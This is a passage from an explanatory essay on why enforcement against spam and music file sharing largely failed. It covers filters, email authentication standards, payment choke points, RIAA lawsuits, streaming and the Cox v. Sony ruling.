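One large internet provider told the FTC that in 2003 it collected 45 million spam messages in accounts set up as bait. It could link only 2.6 million of them, about 6 percent, to anyone. Those messages came from 271 senders, and the provider had enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of them. Identifying the 91 took about 12,100 hours, or 133 hours each, before any litigation. A lawsuit could then cost from under $100,000 to more than $2 million. In Becker's terms, p (the probability of punishment) was tiny, and raising it was very expensive. The FTC recommended fixing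 email first, so that a message could no longer carry a false sender domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign).

### Could a stronger law have worked?

Coyne argues that Congress chose to make the law weak. Legislators gave the FTC new duties but no extra money, and they did not give recipients the right to sue. They settled for letting recipients opt out, and they overrode state laws, which ended experiments that might have shown what worked. Congress had been stricter in 1991, when it banned unsolicited fax advertisements, and the courts upheld that ban because advertisers were shifting their costs onto recipients. Coyne blames a belief that the internet was ungovernable, and lobbying by advertisers who did not want to deal with dozens of state laws.

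The FTC would reply that Britain tried opt-in and it did not help. Spam made up 54.9 percent of the country's incoming email when the British rule took effect in December 2003 and 60.1 percent by April 2004, according to the filtering company Brightmail. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four months is a short trial and British law could do little about spammers in other countries. The FTC had no reliable estimate of how much spam came from inside the United States, so an American ban might have reached more of it.

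The hours spent on those 91 spammers are a harder objection to answer. Private lawsuits would have added plaintiffs, but each would still have had to find the spammer. Coyne accepts that tracing spam is difficult and that the states might not have found a complete solution. A stricter law would probably have made a real difference to advertising from ordinary shops, which have names and addresses and generally obey rules. It would have done much less about hidden sellers of fake medicines, who were already breaking the law that Congress passed.

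### How a Bayesian filter works

Filters avoid the problem of finding the sender, because they only need to recognise the message. Early filters used hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, but also 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. Stricter rules caught more of both. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) clearly explains how a filter can learn from examples instead. Graham was not the first to try this, and *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) acknowledges papers from 1998.

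The filter starts with two piles of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. Graham had about 4,000 of each. For every word, it calculates the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

p = (b ÷ B) ÷ (b ÷ B + 2g ÷ G)

Here b and g are the numbers of times the word occurs in the spam and in the legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages. The 2 makes the filter less likely to classify a message as spam. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, p is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The filter ignores very rare words and keeps every p between 0.01 and 0.99.

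When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

It is easier to follow with odds. Each word's probability p becomes odds of p ÷ (1 − p), and multiplying the fifteen odds together gives the odds that the message is spam. One of Graham's examples is a business proposal that contained these words:

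| Word | Probability of spam | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 each | 99 each |
| enter | 0.908 | 9.8 |
| quality | 0.892 | 8.3 |
| investment | 0.857 | 6.0 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.7 |
| very | 0.148 | 0.17 |
| organization | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| supported, people's | 0.090 each | 0.099 each |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| standardization | 0.073 | 0.079 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.047 each | 0.050 each |

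The odds for the seven suspicious words multiply to about 2.2 billion, and those for the eight innocent ones to about 1 in 237 million. The combined odds are 9.3 to 1, so P is 9.3 ÷ 10.3, or 0.903. This is just over Graham's threshold of 0.9, so the message goes into the spam folder. With a neutral word in place of "madam", P would have been about 0.09 and the message would have reached the inbox. Most messages fall much further from the threshold.

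Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. He was testing his own invention on his own email, so other people might get different results. The filter worked well partly because it was tuned to the mail he received. He wrote about programming, so a message that mentioned the programming language Lisp was almost certainly from somebody he wanted to hear from. One spam got through because it happened to be full of programming terms.

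Spammers can try misspelling words to get past a filter like this, but it soon learns the misspellings, which are even stronger evidence of spam because honest people rarely use them. Graham had thought it naive to expect stricter laws to reduce spam, but he later saw that they could help filters, because spammers who wanted to look legitimate added legal notices about how to unsubscribe, which a filter can easily recognise.

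### Why computational postage fails

Another idea was to charge for email. In 2004 Bill Gates proposed a kind of postage, which never caught on. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had already suggested a version without money in 1992. A sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, an approach known as proof of work.

In the best-known system, hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a function that produces an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. This can take thousands or millions of attempts, but the recipient can check the result by running the function once. A delay of a few seconds per message would hardly bother an ordinary person, but someone sending millions of messages would need a great many computers.

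Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Running one cost about $1 a day, and a spammer might want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had at times paid as much as 0.1 cents per message, so 2,000 messages a day would bring in the $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so to keep a computer below 2,000 messages, each puzzle has to take

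86,400 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 43 seconds.

But spammers were already stealing other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that they had a million of them. People sent about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so to keep spam down to 1 percent of that, the million machines could send only 250 million messages, or 250 each. Each puzzle would then have to take

86,400 ÷ 250 ≈ 346 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. At 346 seconds each, the puzzles would take almost six hours of computing. Many people send far more than the average, or send most of their messages in a short burst. Using records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that puzzles this hard would hold up 5 to 13 percent of legitimate users during the hours when they were sending mail. Spammers who solved the puzzles on stolen machines would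 not pay for the electricity.

According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Other researchers proposed giving easier puzzles to senders with a good record. That could work, but a mail provider that already knows which senders to trust has much less need for puzzles.

### What spam earns, and who takes the payments

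The San Diego researchers who infiltrated Storm also measured how much money its spam made. Some of their computers posed as part of the botnet and passed orders from its operators to the machines that sent the messages. In spring 2008 the researchers changed some of these orders so that the links led to their own harmless copy of an online pharmacy. The copy showed an error message at the checkout, so they counted attempts to buy and never took anyone's money. These were the results over 26 days:

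| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,732. Paying someone else to send the spam, at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, would have cost more than $25,000, so the researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending it on their own behalf. They had access to only about 1.5 percent of the botnet and estimated that all of it earned around $7,000 a day from the pharmacy. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 orders.

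Graham had predicted that good filters would make spam stop working and that spammers would then give up. He put the response rate in 2002 at no more than 15 per million. The Storm botnet's rate was 0.08 per million, almost 200 times lower, although the two figures come from different campaigns and methods. Response rates may well have collapsed as he expected, but sending was so cheap for botnet owners that spam still paid.

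Its profits were thin enough, though, that a new expense could hurt. Many of the same researchers next looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They followed links in spam for medicines, replica goods and software, and bought some of the products to see which banks received the payments.

| What the seller needs | Concentration | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar sold almost 40% | Often under $1 |
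| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, or a hijacked computer |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Setup fees, and days or weeks of checks |

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. Sellers also depended on Visa and Mastercard, since no other card networks reached enough Western customers. The researchers suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. The blacklist could be updated after a few test purchases, faster than sellers could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that closing the three banks would not end spam. Some spam, such as messages that carry viruses,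 involves no payment from the recipient.

Companies whose products the sellers were copying soon tried something similar. They made test purchases, identified the banks and complained to the card networks. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed the banking relationships of counterfeit drug and software sellers over two years that included this campaign. Banks closed many of the accounts, and some software sellers could no longer take cards. Other sellers found new banks and began screening customers to keep out investigators. Pressure on payments worked as long as somebody kept making test purchases and complaining, and it worked best where a large company had a trademark to defend.

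### Sender authentication

The FTC had asked for authentication in 2004, and the industry then developed three standards that work together. All rely on the domain name system, a public directory where domain owners can publish information for other computers to read.

The oldest is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on it. SPF checks a return address that the servers exchange in the background, which leaves a gap because the "From" line that the reader sees can be different. SPF also tends to fail when somebody forwards a message, since the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list.

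DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses the public-key cryptography that Diffie and Hellman introduced. The sending server signs each message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. The receiving server uses the public key to check that the message was signed with the domain's private key and that the signed parts have not changed since. A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but it too can belong to a different domain from the one in the "From" line.

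DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes an instruction to deliver failing messages anyway, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

Suppose a criminal sends an email that seems to come from bank.example but uses crook.example as the hidden return address. The message passes SPF because the criminal owns crook.example. Under DMARC, the receiving mail server also compares crook.example with the bank.example in the "From" line. Because they differ, the server follows the bank's instruction to reject the message.

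The same criminal can buy the domain bank-security.example for a dollar, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, so a mail provider can keep a record of what each domain sends. The provider still needs a filter to decide whether to deliver the message.

For years many senders did not authenticate their mail, until the largest mail providers made it a condition of delivery. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing, honour those requests within two days and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer email services in May 2025.

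Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. That is a big change in how companies send email, but spam may have fallen much less, because some unauthenticated mail was legitimate and some spammers now authenticate theirs.

The new rules are stricter than the law. CAN-SPAM gives a company ten business days to act on a request to unsubscribe. The FTC is unlikely to pursue a company that ignores the request, but the company's mail may stop arriving if it breaks Google's rules.

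### How much spam is left

Spammers still send an estimated 160 billion messages a day, nearly half of all email, according to Coyne. In June 2004 Brightmail put the share at 65 percent, from which Laurie and Clayton calculated a volume of about 47 billion messages a day. The estimates come from different sources, but they suggest that spam's share of email has fallen while its volume has more than tripled.

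Much less spam reaches anyone. The San Diego researchers sent Storm's pharmacy messages to test accounts in 2008, and about 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about 130 in 100,000. These figures cover a single campaign. Google now says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing (messages that try to steal passwords or money) and malicious software. A provider can't count the spam it mistakes for real mail, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Even if every provider blocked 99.9 percent of spam, about 160 million spam messages would reach inboxes every day.

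That result is tolerable for most people, and it came mainly from technical controls and the companies that run them. Those companies now have a lot of power over email. A small organisation with its own mail server has to meet the requirements of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and it has no court to appeal to if one of them blocks it by mistake.

In 2014 a decision by Yahoo alone broke mailing lists all over the internet. The company told other providers to reject any message that claimed to come from a Yahoo address but failed DMARC. This stopped a wave of forgeries, but it also blocked messages that Yahoo users sent through mailing lists. A list typically adds a footer or changes the subject line, which invalidates the DKIM signature, and then sends the message from its own server, which is not in Yahoo's SPF record. The people who ran the lists had to change their software.

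Filters also lose legitimate mail, and the losses are hard to measure because the recipient often never finds out. Graham thought missing a real email was about ten times worse than receiving a spam email. He also noticed that better filters make each mistake more dangerous, because people who trust their filter stop checking the spam folder.

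## Music file sharing, from Napster to licensed streaming

When two people share a song, both want the copy to arrive, so neither has a reason to filter it out, as someone receiving spam does. The person who objects is the copyright owner, who takes no part in the transfer and usually doesn't know about it.

Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, explains that for about 270 years after copyright began in 1710, it relied on "gatekeepers", the publishers, record manufacturers and film studios without which nobody could copy on a large scale. Owners sued bootleggers who pressed and sold records, but Wu found hardly any American case before 1990 against an individual for copying at home. In 1971 a House committee described home taping as "common and unrestrained" and wrote that copyright was never meant to stop it.

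Wu compares the programmers who attacked this system to tax lawyers. A tax lawyer can find a gap between what the law is meant to achieve and what it can reach in practice, then arrange a client's affairs to fit that gap. File-sharing programs made mass distribution look like home copying, and nobody had ever enforced the law against home copying.

### Napster's index

Napster opened in June 1999. When a user signed in, the program sent the company's servers a list of the songs on that user's hard drive. Other users searched the combined list, and when one of them chose a song, the server connected that person's computer to the one that had it. The song then went directly from one computer to the other, so Napster never stored any music. *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement* (Klumpp, 2012) reports that the combined list had about 80 million songs at its peak. In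 February 2001 Napster had about 26 million active users, and analysts estimated that they traded nearly three billion songs that month.

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999. Its best defence was a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony was not liable for what people did with its video recorders, which had lawful uses and were out of Sony's control once sold. But Napster could control what its users did. Every search went through its servers, and it could lock out anyone who offered infringing files. The record companies notified it of thousands of such files and then showed that the files were still available. The courts ordered Napster to block songs once it had been notified of them. Napster could not do this reliably for so many users, and it shut down in July 2001.

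### Networks without a centre

Programmers drew the obvious lesson and started to move the index off any single company's servers. Klumpp points out that copyright owners generally went after whichever part of a network was most centralised:

| Network | Where the index was | Whom the industry went after |
|---|---|---|
| Napster (1999) | The company's servers | Napster |
| OpenNap (1999) | Volunteers' servers | The volunteers, most of whom quit when threatened in 2002 |
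| eDonkey (2000) | Independent servers | The largest server, and a software developer that settled for $30 million |
| Gnutella and FastTrack (2000) | Users' own computers | Software companies, then users |
| BitTorrent (2001) | Websites, and later users' computers too | The websites |

At first, Gnutella had no servers. A computer looking for a song sent a request to its neighbours on the network, which passed it to their neighbours, and so on for a limited number of steps. If each computer passes a request to three new ones, seven steps reach 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 2,187 = 3,279 computers. That is enough to find a popular song, but one search creates thousands of messages. In July 2000 a court order against Napster sent thousands of its users to Gnutella, which collapsed and was unusable for more than a month.

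A file-sharing network needs some central control to be fast and reliable and to keep out fake files, but whoever has that control can be sued. Wu thinks this trade-off is the main limit on designing around the law. FastTrack, the network behind the program KaZaA, was a compromise in which the computers of users with fast connections did most of the searching. By 2002 it had two to four million users online at any time. KaZaA's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, and another FastTrack company, Grokster, kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

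The design protected the companies in court at first. In 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and the makers of a similar program, Morpheus, because their users could have kept sharing even if both companies had switched off every computer they owned. Wu doubted that the ruling would survive, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes software clearly aiming to promote infringement. Several companies closed or added filters, and their users moved to unfiltered programs.

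By then, BitTorrent had changed how copying worked. It splits a file into small pieces, and each user downloads pieces from many others while uploading the pieces already received. The program gives faster downloads to people who upload. Users find files through websites, the best known of which is The Pirate Bay. A Swedish court convicted four men connected with that site in 2009, but it stayed online.

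Wu did not expect this method to defeat laws in general. It suited copyright because copyright depended on gatekeepers and most people did not think home copying was wrong. The method also depended on other people obeying the law, since record buyers paid for the music that file sharers enjoyed for free.

### Suing 35,000 people

The record companies began suing users because shutting down any one company would no longer end the sharing. In September 2003 their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced 261 lawsuits in one day. It had targeted some 35,000 people by December 2008, when it said it would stop.

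The RIAA's investigators used the same programs as file sharers to search for songs and record the internet addresses of the computers offering them. They pursued people who shared songs rather than those who only downloaded them, because anyone on the network could see what a computer offered. Only the internet provider could connect an address to a name. At first the RIAA could demand names without going to a judge, but Verizon challenged this and won on appeal in December 2003. After that, the RIAA had to file a lawsuit to get each name.

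The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign, reports that most people settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, since a lawyer would usually have cost more (EFF 2008). One of the first to settle was a twelve-year-old girl in public housing in New York, who paid $2,000. The RIAA also accused a grandmother of downloading rap with KaZaA, though the program did not run on her Macintosh. It dropped that case, and a spokesperson explained, "When you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin."

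The first case to reach a jury was against Jammie Thomas, a single mother in Minnesota. In 2007 the jury ordered her to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, or $9,250 each. The judge threw out the verdict and asked Congress to lower the penalties, but after two more trials an appeals court restored the original sum.

The odds of being sued can only be estimated roughly, because the number of file sharers is uncertain. In 2005, the last full year for which the RIAA announced its numbers, total lawsuits rose by 8,650, from 7,437 to 16,087. Pew, a research organisation, estimated in early 2004 that more than 20 million Americans used file-sharing software, while the market research firm NPD counted 7.8 million households downloading music this way in March 2007. The risk was greater for people who shared files, and when researchers at Xerox studied Gnutella in 2000, almost 70 percent of its users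 shared nothing. If the same was true of Pew's 20 million, only about 6 million faced this greater risk.

| Who was at risk | Chance of a lawsuit in 2005 | Expected cost at $3,000 | Expected cost at $11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million users | 1 in 2,300 | $1.30 | $4.76 |
| 7.8 million households | 1 in 900 | $3.33 | $12.20 |
| 6 million people who shared files | 1 in 700 | $4.33 | $15.86 |

These figures are rough because the RIAA's early counts do not quite add up. The true number of suits in 2005 may have been nearer 10,200, which would raise the chances and costs in the table by about 18 percent. Even so, somebody who copied ten albums a year saved about $150, so under Becker's rule the lawsuits should have deterred hardly anyone who weighed the expected cost against the savings.

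Klumpp gives a theoretical reason why legal threats might have worked. In the model, two people each have a song the other wants, worth V, and sharing carries an expected legal cost of r. If both share, each gains V − r. If one of them stops sharing, that person still gets the other's song and gains the full V. Each does better by not sharing, whatever the other does, but if neither shares, both get nothing. This is true however small r is, so in theory even an expected cost of $1 could end sharing on a network.

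In practice, file-sharing networks always had enough to download. On Gnutella, 1 percent of the computers that shared files provided nearly half of all search results, so a network could lose most of its sharers and still have the popular songs. Many KaZaA users shared files without knowing it because the program did so by default. BitTorrent also gave people a selfish reason to upload.

### Did the lawsuits deter anyone?

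The best-known evidence that the lawsuits reduced downloading comes from Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*. Pew telephoned 1,358 adult internet users between 18 November and 14 December 2003. Fourteen percent said they downloaded music, down from 29 percent in the spring, before the lawsuits. The share downloading on a typical day fell from 4 percent to 1 percent.

Pew asked people to admit to a stranger that they were doing something for which others were being sued, and it acknowledged that some might have become less willing to do so. It also left out everyone under 18, although teenagers were among the heaviest users.

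Pew's report also included figures that did not depend on people answering a survey honestly. The company comScore had software on the computers of a panel of consumers, and it found that the number using KaZaA, by far the biggest program, fell by 15 percent between November 2002 and November 2003. That is much less than a halving. Three other programs lost between 9 and 59 percent of their users. Some of the decline may have come before the lawsuits, and some of the people who left these programs probably moved to newer ones that comScore did not list.

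To find out whether file sharing was declining, Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues measured traffic on a major link between San Jose and Seattle for their paper *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* Newer programs avoided their usual ports (the numbered channels that normally identify a program) to disguise themselves, so the researchers also looked for identifying strings of characters at the start of each packet of data. By their preferred estimate, file sharing rose from 8 to 14 percent of southbound traffic between May 2003 and January 2004, and fell from 10.7 to 9.9 percent of northbound traffic. The northbound figures contradict the abstract's claim that the proportion never fell in any of their data.

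Still, the measurements show no collapse in either direction. But each lasted only an hour, and the first was in the morning while the second was in the afternoon, when more people may have been using the internet at home. Traffic is also a poor guide to the number of people sharing music, because one film takes up as much space as hundreds of songs. Half of the music sharers could have stopped without traffic falling if the rest had started downloading films.

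Later figures mostly show growth. Pew's survey showed downloading rising again by February 2004, partly because of legal services. EFF cites the monitoring firm BigChampagne's finding that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. The RIAA preferred to compare sharing with the growth of the internet. It pointed out that the number of households downloading from these networks rose by only 13 percent between 2003 and 2007, while the number with broadband more than doubled (Gain, 2008, *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation*). That means the proportion of broadband households downloading from them fell by over 40 percent. The lawsuits may have contributed to this fall, but keen file sharers were also among the first to buy broadband, and later buyers may have been less interested.

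Economists who monitored more than 2,000 individual sharers probably came closest to measuring the lawsuits' effect. Most of the heavy sharers offered fewer files after the lawsuits began, so the campaign frightened people, particularly in its first few months and particularly those with the most to lose. But plenty of music remained available, and a person who stopped sharing could keep downloading at almost no risk.

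### Copynorms

The RIAA also hoped to change people's minds. In its own surveys, the share of people who knew that free downloading or sharing was illegal rose from 37 percent in 2003 to 73 percent a few years later, though the RIAA seems to have changed the question. These figures don't show whether more people came to think it was wrong.

*Copynorms* (Schultz, 2006) is named for the social norms about copying, which often differ from copyright law. Schultz argues that copyright is hard to enforce against individuals, so it can work only if most people obey it because they think they should. He compares copyright owners to Ellickson's ranchers, who often did not insist on their legal rights. Academics, for example, rarely object when someone copies their articles, because they want readers.

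The norm on home copying was older than the internet. In a 1989 survey for Congress, 63 percent of people thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend, and 76 percent thought it unacceptable to sell copies. File-sharing programs involved no money and described their users as a community, so using them seemed acceptable under the same norm. In 2000, 78 percent of music downloaders told Pew that they did not consider downloading stealing. But the norm had developed when a person could make only a few tapes for friends, and file-sharing programs let people share music with a few million strangers.

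Depoorter and Van Hiel (2015), in *Copyright Alert Enforcement*, compared surveys of college students from around 2003, 2011 and 2014, a period that included the mass lawsuits and the much gentler Copyright Alert System that followed. Under this system, agreed in 2011, internet providers sent customers up to six warnings and could then slow their connections. Most students did not consider illegal downloading immoral, and their views hardly changed over the decade. They were more likely to call the industry's policy unjust and disproportionate when considering the alert system than the lawsuits, apparently because they disliked being watched by their internet provider.

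Depoorter and Van Hiel think harsh enforcement had strengthened the students' opposition, which made it too late for a gentler approach. This is plausible, but their surveys are better evidence that attitudes stayed the same than that the lawsuits hardened them. They also surveyed only students, who had less money than most people and had grown up with free music. The surveys do make clear that ten years of punishment and education failed to create a norm against downloading.

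### Copy protection and the darknet argument

Record companies had meanwhile tried to make copying impossible. Some sold CDs that were supposed to be unreadable on a computer. In 2002 people found they could defeat one kind by drawing over the edge of the disc with a felt-tip pen, and in 2003 a Princeton student got round another by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc. The worst failure came in 2005, when Sony BMG had to recall discs that secretly installed software that left customers' computers open to viruses.

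In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, had explained why better locks would not solve the problem. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copyrighted files, including handing a disc to a friend. It started from three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
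2. People will copy it if they can and if they want to.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three are true, a lock has to stop everybody, because one person who breaks it can supply copies to everyone else, and most users never need to know how it works. Making the lock twice as hard to break gains a company almost nothing unless nobody can break it. The lock also makes things worse for paying customers, who are the only people who still have to deal with it. The engineers concluded that a company competing with the darknet should try to be convenient and cheap.

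The first assumption was plainly true of music, since record companies were still selling millions of unprotected CDs. Even perfect copy protection would not have stopped someone from recording the sound as it played. The third was less certain in 2002, when many homes used slow telephone connections, but it became truer every year. People also shared music without the internet. NPD found in 2007 that copying CDs among friends accounted for 37 percent of music consumption, more than file sharing did.

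Only the second assumption has changed. Copying a song is far easier today than it was in 2002, but most people no longer bother.

Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, sold songs with fairly weak copy protection. Customers could put a song on a CD and copy it back to the computer without the protection. The protection mainly kept the songs from playing on portable players other than Apple's, which gave Apple a great deal of power over the record companies. EMI began to sell unprotected songs in 2007, the other large companies followed, and in 2009 Apple removed the protection from the songs in its store.

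Subscription services still encrypt their music. Their customers have less reason to object, because they are paying for access to a library only for as long as they subscribe. The encryption stops a subscriber from downloading the entire library and cancelling the next day, though it does not keep the songs off the darknet.

### Licensed downloads and streaming

At first, legal services did not seem to be replacing illegal downloads. EFF reported in 2008 that iTunes had sold five billion songs, but the record industry's international trade group, IFPI, estimated that there were 20 illegal downloads for every legal one. A song on iTunes cost about a dollar, so filling a large music player legally would have cost thousands.

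Streaming subscriptions removed the price of each extra song. Spotify opened in Sweden and several other European countries in 2008, with a free version funded by advertising and an ad-free monthly subscription. For people who listened to a lot of music, streaming was about as convenient as file sharing, and often more so, because it had no fake files or viruses and required no storage. Klumpp, an economist, discloses that he used Napster as a graduate student and became a "(mostly) satisfied paying subscriber" to streaming services after finding a permanent job.

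Record companies worried that streaming would replace sales as well as piracy. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (2015), the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that it did both. They estimated that every 137 streams on Spotify replaced one sale of a song. The industry earned about $0.82 from a sale and $0.007 from a stream, so it exchanged

$0.82 for 137 × $0.007 = $0.96.

Given the uncertainty in these estimates, they concluded that streaming had roughly no effect on the industry's revenue at that point. This is a weaker claim than the usual story that Spotify rescued the music business. But their data came from the early years of streaming, and far more people pay for subscriptions now.

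### Anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden

France and Sweden strengthened their laws just as legal services were improving, so the two approaches can be compared. In 2009 France passed its law, known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it. The agency sent file sharers two warnings, and after a third offence a judge could fine them or suspend their internet connection. The law applied only to peer-to-peer networks.

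Brett Danaher and colleagues, in a study cited by Depoorter and Van Hiel, compared iTunes sales in France with sales in other European countries. They estimated that growing awareness of the law raised song sales by 22.5 percent and album sales by 25 percent, which are large effects for a law that had punished almost nobody. However, anything else that made iTunes more popular in France at the time could also have contributed, and they did not follow sales long enough to show whether the increase lasted. France abolished the suspension penalty in 2013.

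Sweden's law took effect in April 2009 and let copyright owners go to court to get the names of people behind internet addresses. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent in the first six months. After that, both effects almost disappeared. The economists suspected that people had noticed how rarely anyone enforced the law.

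The American lawsuits may have followed a similar pattern, with people reacting sharply to the news and then gradually returning to old habits. A new law or a wave of lawsuits can make people temporarily overestimate the chance of punishment. If a good legal service is available then, some may try it and stay. That would help explain why the French law seems to have increased sales, but nobody has shown that many people switched this way.

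### Content ID

A lot of unlicensed music had moved to YouTube by then. This meant there was a gatekeeper again, because YouTube stores the videos itself and can check each one before anyone watches it. American law requires a host like YouTube to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains, but does not generally require it to look for any. YouTube began looking anyway in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion.

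Copyright owners give YouTube copies of their recordings, and its Content ID software reduces each one to a "fingerprint", a compact description of how it sounds or looks. The software compares every new video with these fingerprints and can usually recognise a song even if the uploader has changed its speed or talked over it. The owner decides in advance whether YouTube will block a matching video, leave it up and report how many people watch it, or leave it up and give the owner the advertising money.

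A teenager who puts a hit song behind a holiday video is probably infringing copyright, but the record company now usually prefers to be paid. Copyright owners made about 2.2 billion claims through YouTube's Content ID in 2024 and chose payment in more than 90 percent of cases. By the end of that year, YouTube had paid them a total of $12 billion.

The software cannot tell whether a use is lawful, such as when a reviewer quotes a few seconds of a song. In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed 3.7 million of about 720 million claims and won 60 percent of the disputes. Only 0.3 percent of all claims were therefore found to be wrong, but that was still 2.2 million in six months. The real number is probably higher, because many people do not know that they can object or are afraid to.

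### Cox v. Sony

The record companies had more trouble with internet providers, which carry files without storing them. They sent Cox Communications, a large American provider, more than 160,000 notices about customers who were sharing music, and complained that Cox kept most of those customers connected. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for the copying of more than 10,000 works. The jury awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

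On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding by nine votes to none, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner must prove either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Knowing about the infringement and doing nothing is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule was too narrow. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that she wanted to keep other ways of holding a company responsible for what its customers do.

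An American internet provider now has much less reason to disconnect a customer for sharing music. It may still do so voluntarily, but the main voluntary scheme, the Copyright Alert System, ended in 2017. Courts in Britain and many other countries can order providers to block piracy websites without deciding whether the providers are to blame.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, the music industry stressed that the ruling covers only companies that do not copy, host or publish infringing material themselves. This limit matters because most people now get their music from companies that host it. The same decision would have hurt the record companies much more in 2003 than it did in 2026.

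### What the industry lost and got back

Most economists who have studied the question think that piracy reduced sales. In *Do Copyright Professors Pay Attention To Economists?*, Hughes and Smith (2024) count 34 peer-reviewed studies of music, films, books and television published between 2003 and 2020. Twenty-nine found that piracy hurt legal sales and five did not. Smith co-wrote the French study and several of the others, so he is not a neutral judge, but the count is lopsided enough that this probably matters little. Estimates of the size of the damage vary more. Some of the decline in music sales would have happened anyway, because iTunes let people buy single songs instead of whole albums.

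American recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999, when Napster opened, to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s. It has since risen to $17.7 billion, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is still roughly a third below the 1999 figure, which would be about $27 billion in 2024 money. Worldwide, recorded music earned $29.6 billion in 2024, 69 percent of it from streaming.

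People still pirate music. In a 2023 IFPI survey of 26 countries, 29 percent of respondents said they had used unlicensed ways to get music, often by saving the audio from a YouTube video. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted about 14 billion visits to music piracy sites in 2024, out of 216 billion to piracy sites of all kinds. Television piracy sites received far more visits than music sites. One likely reason is that a single music subscription includes nearly every popular song, while viewers need several subscriptions to watch the most popular shows.

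## What the three cases predict, and cases where control held

In all three cases the authorities lost the ability to punish most violators, but the results were very different. Several features of the cases may help explain this:

| | Encryption exports | Spam | Shared music |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule controlled | Programs and devices that scramble messages | Bulk commercial email | Copies of recordings |
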